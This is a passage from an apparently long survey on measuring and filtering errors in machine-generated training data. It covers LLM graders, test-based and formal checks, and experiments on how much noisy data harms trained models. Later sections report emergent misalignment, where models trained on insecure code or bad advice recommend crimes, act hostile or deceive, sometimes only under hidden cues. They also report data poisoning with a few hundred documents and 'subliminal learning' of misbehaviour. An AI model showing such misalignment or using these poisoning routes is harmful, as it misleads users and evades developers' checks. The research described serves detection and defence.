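They also worked out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than an ordinary hand check with the same number of human labels. Suppose the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can judge an unlimited number of examples. Both figures then have to be above about 85% if half the examples are correct, and above about 93% if 90% are correct. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on pairs of chatbot responses that users had already voted on. None was accurate enough, though the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

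They favor this correction over prediction-powered inference because it still works when the human sample has a different share of correct examples from the dataset. For example, their simulated grader accepts 60% of a dataset that is 50% correct. If the human sample is 75% correct, the grader also accepts 75% of that sample, so the average difference between the human and grader labels is zero and prediction-powered inference leaves the estimate at 60%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity gives the true 50%.

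That advantage depends on the grader judging both sets of examples equally well. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions that had an answer key, so their true accuracy was known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The next table shows the estimates of its lead when a third model, Mistral Large, graded the answers.

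| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, one shared set of labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than chance. With one set of labels for both models, the correction uses a single sum and divides the raw gap between the models by that sum minus 1. It can therefore enlarge the gap but never reverse it, and here the raw gap wrongly favored Qwen. The weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead so much that the interval excluded the true gap.

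Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals, and saying whether the models shared one set of labelled examples. If the grader is poor or its error rates differ between models, the report should make a weaker claim, not switch to whichever method gives the best result. The correction can be wrong even when these figures look good. On mathematics questions, the grader's error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model when it was 0.3 points ahead.

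A developer who has drawn the hand-checked examples at random from the dataset already satisfies the main assumption of prediction-powered inference, and the weighted version will usually give the narrower interval. The correction by sensitivity and specificity is useful when the labels come from an older or deliberately unbalanced set, provided the grader detects new errors as reliably as old ones. Newer generators can make much more convincing errors, so a developer should check this reliability with at least some fresh labels.

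### Checking by running tests

A program can test some outputs without a judge. If the instruction asks for code, the developer can run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Cui and Wang did this for their programming data, and 46.9% of the examples passed, whereas ChatGPT had judged 80.5% of the instructions sound. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a sound instruction can have a wrong solution. ChatGPT had also written the solutions and the tests, so an example could fail because of a bad test as well as bad code.

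Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, measured how often that sort of problem occurs. They took 300 generated Python examples, of which a model's tests had accepted 200 and rejected 100. Junior programmers judged whether the tests were correct and complete, then wrote more, especially for unusual inputs and errors. Two senior programmers reviewed and extended their work.

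Only 21% of the model's test sets were both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, so faulty code could still pass them. For instance, a test set for a function that sorts a list might not include an empty list. These percentages exclude 27 examples that the programmers were unsure about.

The model's tests also rejected good code, since 49% of the solutions that failed them passed the junior programmers' tests. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was barely above chance (kappa 0.07), while the junior and senior programmers' tests agreed at 0.77. If the 49% and the 0.07 refer to the same expert tests, only about 57% of the solutions that the model's tests accepted would have passed the experts' tests, so passing the model's tests would be very weak evidence that a solution was right.

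Removing the faulty tests did not help much. Kappa was still only 0.09 among examples whose model-written tests the programmers had confirmed as correct, which suggests that missing cases are a large part of the problem. These were the simplest tests in the study. Gureja and colleagues generated stricter tests by showing the model a solution and asking for cases the first tests had missed, but they did not put them through the same human review.

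Adding more tests of the same kind can change what the surviving examples are like. As Gureja and colleagues required solutions to pass more tests, from one up to four, the share of hard problems in the data fell. A hard problem gives both the solution and the tests more chances to go wrong. A dataset could therefore have a higher correctness rate after stricter filtering partly because the difficult tasks had gone, much as a generator can look more accurate by writing easier ones. (Whether stricter filtering produces a better trained model is a separate matter.)

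Language models can also grade code by reading it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini each picked a solution they considered correct from several attempts at every problem, and their selections overlapped by 49%. Each model's selections overlapped by only about a third with those based on the stricter tests. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a problem can have several correct solutions. But two developers who both describe their data as "verified" may still have kept quite different examples.

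### Checking by formal proof

A formal proof can cover all inputs, including cases that a test might miss. The developer states a claim in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, the claim as stated is true, and no human rater needs to read the argument.

However, the checker has no access to what the instruction's author meant. Suppose an instruction asks for a proof about a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 4, but the formal version has a 1 in place of the 3. No such triangle exists, so the assumptions contradict each other and any claim follows from them. The checker would correctly accept a proof that is useless as an answer to the original request. The formal language can also cause less obvious mismatches. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0,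 and a statement that is true of ordinary subtraction can become false, or the reverse.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* found that language models still make mistakes when they translate into formal language, so a human still needs to check the translation. This check is much shorter because the rater compares only the few lines of the formal claim with the instruction and can ignore a proof of several hundred lines. The resulting rate of faithful translations is subject to sampling error and rater error, like any other hand-checked rate.

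### A verifier tested on 500 human verdicts

Many tasks have no formal statement or test, but a developer can sometimes set the right answer before the text is written. In *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a program draws a set of facts from a causal model, such as a patient's diagnosis and temperature. A language model then writes a document, such as a clinical note, that must include them. A verifier compares the document with the facts and reports any mismatch to the language model, which gets up to ten attempts to write an acceptable version.

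Rules are enough to check numbers and simple categories. For free-text descriptions, the verifier uses a small language model to score how strongly the note implies the fact, and accepts facts that score above 0.85. Cheng and colleagues chose this threshold using 200 separate examples, then compared the verifier's decisions with human verdicts on 500 others.

| Threshold | Accepted cases that were right | Right cases that it accepted | Final accepted samples with an error that people noticed |
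|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 87.1% | 99.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.85 | 96.1% | 96.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 99.8% | 78.2% | 0.8% |

A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but rejects more good text. In this system, the language model rewrites rejected text, so rejecting a correct passage may introduce a new mistake. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered the accuracy of the accepted data from 99.1% to 94.3%.

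The verifier's task is simpler than most grading because it only compares a text with a list of facts. It cannot check whether the list itself is correct. If the causal model links a disease to the wrong symptom, every note can still pass.

The published figures also omit the verifier's specificity, the share of wrong cases it rejected, which a developer would need to correct a rate. The 96.3% is the verifier's sensitivity, and the 96.1% is its precision, the share of accepted cases that were right. Precision depends on how many of the 500 cases were right. If half were, the verifier's specificity was about 96%. If 90% were, its specificity was only about 65%, and it accepted about a third of the wrong cases. Cheng and colleagues could resolve this by publishing how many right and wrong cases the verifier accepted and how many of each it rejected.

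## Training experiments on how much errors matter

A hand check may show that between 47% and 61% of a dataset is correct, but the developer still has to decide whether that is good enough. The evidence for that decision comes from experiments that train models on faulty data and measure the result. In some experiments a large share of errors did almost no harm, while in others a few per cent of bad examples caused damage. Much of the difference comes from the kind of error and from what the researchers measured.

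### Noisy data that trains good models

Honovich and colleagues made the original case for tolerating errors, using data with a correctness rate of 56.5%. They trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model on 64,000 of their examples. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on 64,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of human-written tasks. They trained a third model on the full generated dataset, including the rephrased instructions.

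| Test | Human-written data | Generated data | Generated data with rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0 tasks | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original wording | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, reworded as questions | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry (basic language skills) | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

Super-Natural Instructions was the only test on which training with the generated data gave clearly worse results than training with human-written data, and there the human-written training data came from the same collection as the test. The generated data was also far cheaper, even counting only the correct examples, at about 3.5 cents each. For the same money, it gave better results even on Super-Natural Instructions.

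The comparison shows that noisy data can compete with human-written data, but not that the errors were harmless. The two datasets also differed in subject, style and variety, and Honovich and colleagues did not train a model on a corrected version of their own examples, so the effect of correcting the errors is unknown.

### Wrong answers with useful reasoning

A more direct test varies only whether the training data is correct. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempt each of 3,000 maths problems 16 times and write out its reasoning. A program checked each final answer against the known one and sorted the attempts into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect. They then trained several models on one set or the other.

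Models trained only on incorrect attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained only on correct ones. Their improvement during training was 94.7% as large, which is a fairer comparison because the models already had some accuracy before training. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, the two groups differed by about one percentage point on average. A hand check of final answers would have rated the correct dataset 100% correct and the incorrect dataset 0%.

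Yu and colleagues argue that the models were learning how to reason, for example by breaking a problem into steps. One arithmetic slip makes the final answer wrong but leaves most of the method intact. The models improved even on problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. One model's accuracy on its own training problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, so it had evidently not memorised the wrong answers. Training on correct attempts instead gave 36.4%.

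Incorrect attempts also helped when correct ones were scarce. A model trained on 512 correct attempts scored 20.4% on the maths tests, and adding 2,560 incorrect ones raised this to 26.4%. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, because each run made 15 passes over its data and more data meant more training steps. The benefit shrank as the number of correct attempts grew.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) had already reported that learning to reason depended on whether the reasoning was coherent as a whole, and was largely robust to local mistakes and miscalculations. A rater who looks only at final answers could therefore reject examples that are useful for training and accept others whose steps are out of order. But these results concern models that already had substantial mathematical ability. If a model has to learn a fact from its training data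 and the data gives the fact wrongly, it has no earlier knowledge to correct the error.

### Wrong labels in prompts

Examples in a prompt can also work with wrong labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly. Yang, Ma and Wei relied on this result in *Auto-ICL* (2023), where models write their own worked examples and instructions before answering a question. They wrote that the correctness of a label "may not be crucial" and did not check the generated examples by hand.

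Such a check might have found errors like the one in their illustration of the method. In one worked example, the question is how many teams there are when two teams join three, but the answer given is six, from adding one girl to five boys.

The examples may not have contributed much to accuracy. Across ten sets of reasoning questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 63.0% with examples it had written and 63.9% when the prompt only told it to think step by step. Adding a generated instruction to the examples raised the average to 68.1%. If examples add little to a prompt, neither the errors in them nor correcting those errors can change accuracy much.

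Prompt examples do matter in other cases. Qiu and colleagues lowered accuracy with correctly labelled examples that were all negated sentences, which pushed the model in one direction. Random labels have no consistent direction, which is probably why a model can rely on what it has already learned about the task instead.

### Random and systematic errors

The same distinction applies to training. Suppose 20% of the labels in a set of film reviews are wrong, and a model learns the most common label for each kind of review. If the errors are random, 80% of the labels for each kind are still right, so the model learns to classify every kind correctly.

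Now suppose all the errors are in reviews with a negation, such as "not bad". These reviews make up a quarter of the data, and 80% of them have the wrong label, so the overall error rate is again 20%. The model learns the wrong label for this kind of review, so it misclassifies a quarter of new reviews.

A check of 200 reviews would find about 40 errors in either dataset. To tell the datasets apart, the rater has to note which reviews contain the errors. About 50 of the 200 reviews would contain a negation. About ten of the 40 errors would be in those 50 reviews if the errors were random, and all 40 would be if they were systematic.

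A fault that looks minor can do great damage if it is systematic. In Honovich and colleagues' comparison of generators, the original GPT-3 often added rambling text after a correct answer. A rater might have excused this, but it was common enough to make the outputs almost useless for training.

### Better answers and stricter filters

To test the value of better answers, Wang and colleagues kept their generated instructions and inputs but had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite every output. Human ratings of the trained model rose by 10%, or about 25 of the 252 test responses if the 10% means percentage points. More data of the original quality would probably not have achieved this, because the ratings had almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. The 10% doesn't measure the harm from errors alone, because the rewritten outputs also had the stronger model's style and level of detail.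 Wang and colleagues describe the result as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of errors directly. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and had a language model grade its answers to 100 new questions. In coding, the share of poor or dangerous answers depended on the training data as follows.

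| Incorrect training examples | Poor or dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 49% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 3% |
| No further training | 4% |

With 100 questions, the results for 10% and 25% errors are indistinguishable from the original model's. The paper concludes that even 10% causes a dramatic decline, but says elsewhere that 10% to 25% has an insignificant effect. The coding results support the second statement. (Two of the authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so benefits from demand for clean data.) For this task, a check would need to rule out an error rate somewhere between 25% and 50%, which a sample of 200 can easily do. But GPT-4o could already code well, so training on correct examples could not improve it much.

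Another approach is to filter out the worst examples. In the 2023 AlpaGasus project, ChatGPT scored the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, and a model trained on the 9,000 or so highest-scoring examples outperformed one trained on all of them. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, cite newer experiments in which training on a verified subset of generated data worked substantially better than training on unverified data, and in some settings better than training on a full human-written dataset.

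Stricter filtering does not always help, however. Sheen and Zhou studied a simple statistical model that predicts a number from several inputs, giving each input a weight. The model generates new answers with some random noise, a verifier keeps those within a distance *δ* of the truth, and the model then learns from the accepted answers. If this second round of training updates only some of the weights, and *δ* is small compared with the noise, the error due to limited data is roughly proportional to

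*δ* + *c*/*δ*

where *c* depends on the errors in the weights that stay fixed. Lowering *δ* makes the accepted answers more accurate, which reduces the first term. It also leaves fewer of them to learn from, which increases the second. The total error therefore falls at first and then rises. Language models are far more complicated, but they face the same trade-off. A developer who raises the correctness rate from 90% to 98% by discarding half the data cannot assume that the trained model will improve.

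Adding a few human-written examples may be a better use of people's time than checking machine-generated ones. For *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) trained models to verify facts and answer questions from a text, replacing more and more of the human-written training data with examples from GPT-3.5. Performance usually fell only slightly until 90% of the data was synthetic, then dropped considerably. Including 125 human-written examples among 5,000 reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data.

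They also estimated how many generated examples would match the benefit of 200 human-written ones. The average was about 17,700 for WANLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and about 1,200 for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. One human-written example was therefore as useful as about 88 generated ones for WANLI and six for FEVER. Honovich and colleagues put the cost of a human-written example at 25 to 50 times that of a generated one. At those prices, getting the same benefit from human-written examples would be cheaper for WANLI but not for FEVER.

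A correctness rate would not necessarily predict this benefit. Ashok and May judged the generated data mainly by its variety, so the human examples may have helped because they were more accurate or because they resembled the tests, which people had also written. For instance, the generated examples copied more wording from the source text, and a rater checking for errors would have no reason to reject them for that.

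### Bad advice and broader misbehaviour

Incorrect data can also affect how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. After training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, some models begin to recommend crimes or express hostility towards people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how many wrong answers in the training data it takes to make a model misaligned. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to the same 6,000 questions in each of several fields, and trained copies of the model on different mixtures. They then asked each copy 44 questions that might elicit malicious or illegal suggestions. Misalignment appeared in copies trained on health advice when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, and in copies trained on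 code when 75% were.

The researchers monitored patterns in the model's internal activity, including one they associate with morally questionable characters. This pattern became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, far less than it took for the model to give misaligned answers in the test.

Ouyang and colleagues found a similar threshold in finance. When 90% of the training answers were wrong, the model gave harmful responses to 22.5% of unrelated questions if the errors were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle. When 75% were wrong, the rates were 9.5% for obvious errors and 5.0% for subtle ones, and at 50% or less both were zero. Training on bad code had no such effect at any error rate.

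Smaller models may be more sensitive to errors. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical advice into a cleaned version of Alpaca and tested whether the trained models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Adding 1% bad advice lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25% from its original value, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 8%.

Their results on a second test, of deception, are less convincing. They conclude that Qwen shows clear misalignment with 2% bad advice, because its deception rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8%. The published percentages fit a test of 180 questions, so the rise is only seven answers. Llama's rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad advice. It was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

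The next table converts these levels into pass marks for a random sample of 200. If a dataset has the stated share of bad examples, the sample has at most a 5% chance of containing as few bad ones as the last column shows.

| Share of bad examples | Effect reported at that share | Most bad examples allowed in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Mild misalignment in GPT-4o (code) | 139 |
| 25% | Misalignment in GPT-4o (health) | 39 |
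| 5% | Internal change in GPT-4o | 4 |
| 1% | Lower honesty in Qwen2.5-7B | No number is low enough |

These pass marks assume that the rater recognises every bad example. If the rater caught only half of them, a dataset with 5% bad examples would pass about 44% of the time. Subtle errors are the easiest to miss, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that they caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

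The thresholds may not apply to ordinary mistakes. In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately produced bad answers, often by instructing a model to be wrong. The errors in a normal dataset are mostly failed attempts at a right answer, like the maths errors that Yu and colleagues used. Raters can help by recording whether following a wrong answer would cause harm, since a wrong sum and an instruction to pour water on burning oil should not count as the same kind of error.

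### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

The higher thresholds could also be artefacts of the tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the insecure training examples. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the data.

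GPT-4o showed the same pattern after training on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip.

Training on good data only sometimes undoes the misalignment caused by bad data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, but their models still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the bad data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that mixing in unrelated conversations reduced misalignment only slightly, and only for some kinds of bad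 advice.

A developer who checked 200 examples of the recipe data by hand would find about 40 poisonous dishes, all of them fish. This pattern would be more useful than the 80% correctness rate, because the developer could use it to choose questions for testing the trained model.

Bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After training, about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. The researchers estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. To test the estimates, they removed selected examples and retrained the model, 12 times for each selection.

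Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Training on a selected 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced rates of up to 60% with one selection and only 20% with another. A rater would have marked every example in both selections as bad advice. A developer also could not easily compile a general list of the worst examples, because the most influential ones differed between models.

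*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that misalignment and recovery from it are both brittle and depend on superficial features of the data, such as the length of the examples. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-14B was trained on good and bad advice in turn, and misalignment rose sharply as soon as training reached the risky data. But the safe financial examples were much longer than the original ones. If such differences affect the results, a threshold measured on one dataset may not hold for another with the same error rate.

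### Defects that a reader would not see

Careful reading may not be enough to recognise dangerous training data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, showed language models 100 training examples from a dataset and asked whether training on the dataset would significantly increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. On a set of cases where the answer was yes half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

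A more elaborate method did better, giving the right answer 69.7% of the time. A language model searched all 1,000 examples for harmful patterns, and a formula combined its findings with how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the untrained model showed it. Chen, Lee and colleagues then used these signals to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples did better in most cases on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. People might judge such data better than the language models did, but the experiment is no reason to assume that reading 100 examples is enough.

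Some dangerous defects are also so rare that a sample will probably miss them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small and nearly constant number of harmful documents could affect models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on much more data. Adding clean data therefore doesn't reduce the danger proportionally, but it does make the harmful documents harder to find by sampling. If 250 of ten million rows were harmful, a random sample of 200 would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. To protect against deliberate tampering, a developer has to control where the data comes from and search all of it.

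Reading every row would still not be enough in some cases. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model can pass on a trait, such as a preference or a tendency to misbehave, through generated data that has no visible connection with the trait. They found this when the generator and the model in training shared a starting model, but not when their starting models differed. Every row of such data could be valid and correct. A developer who suspects the generator of an unwanted trait can switch to a generator built on a different starting model, and test the trained model for the trait directly.
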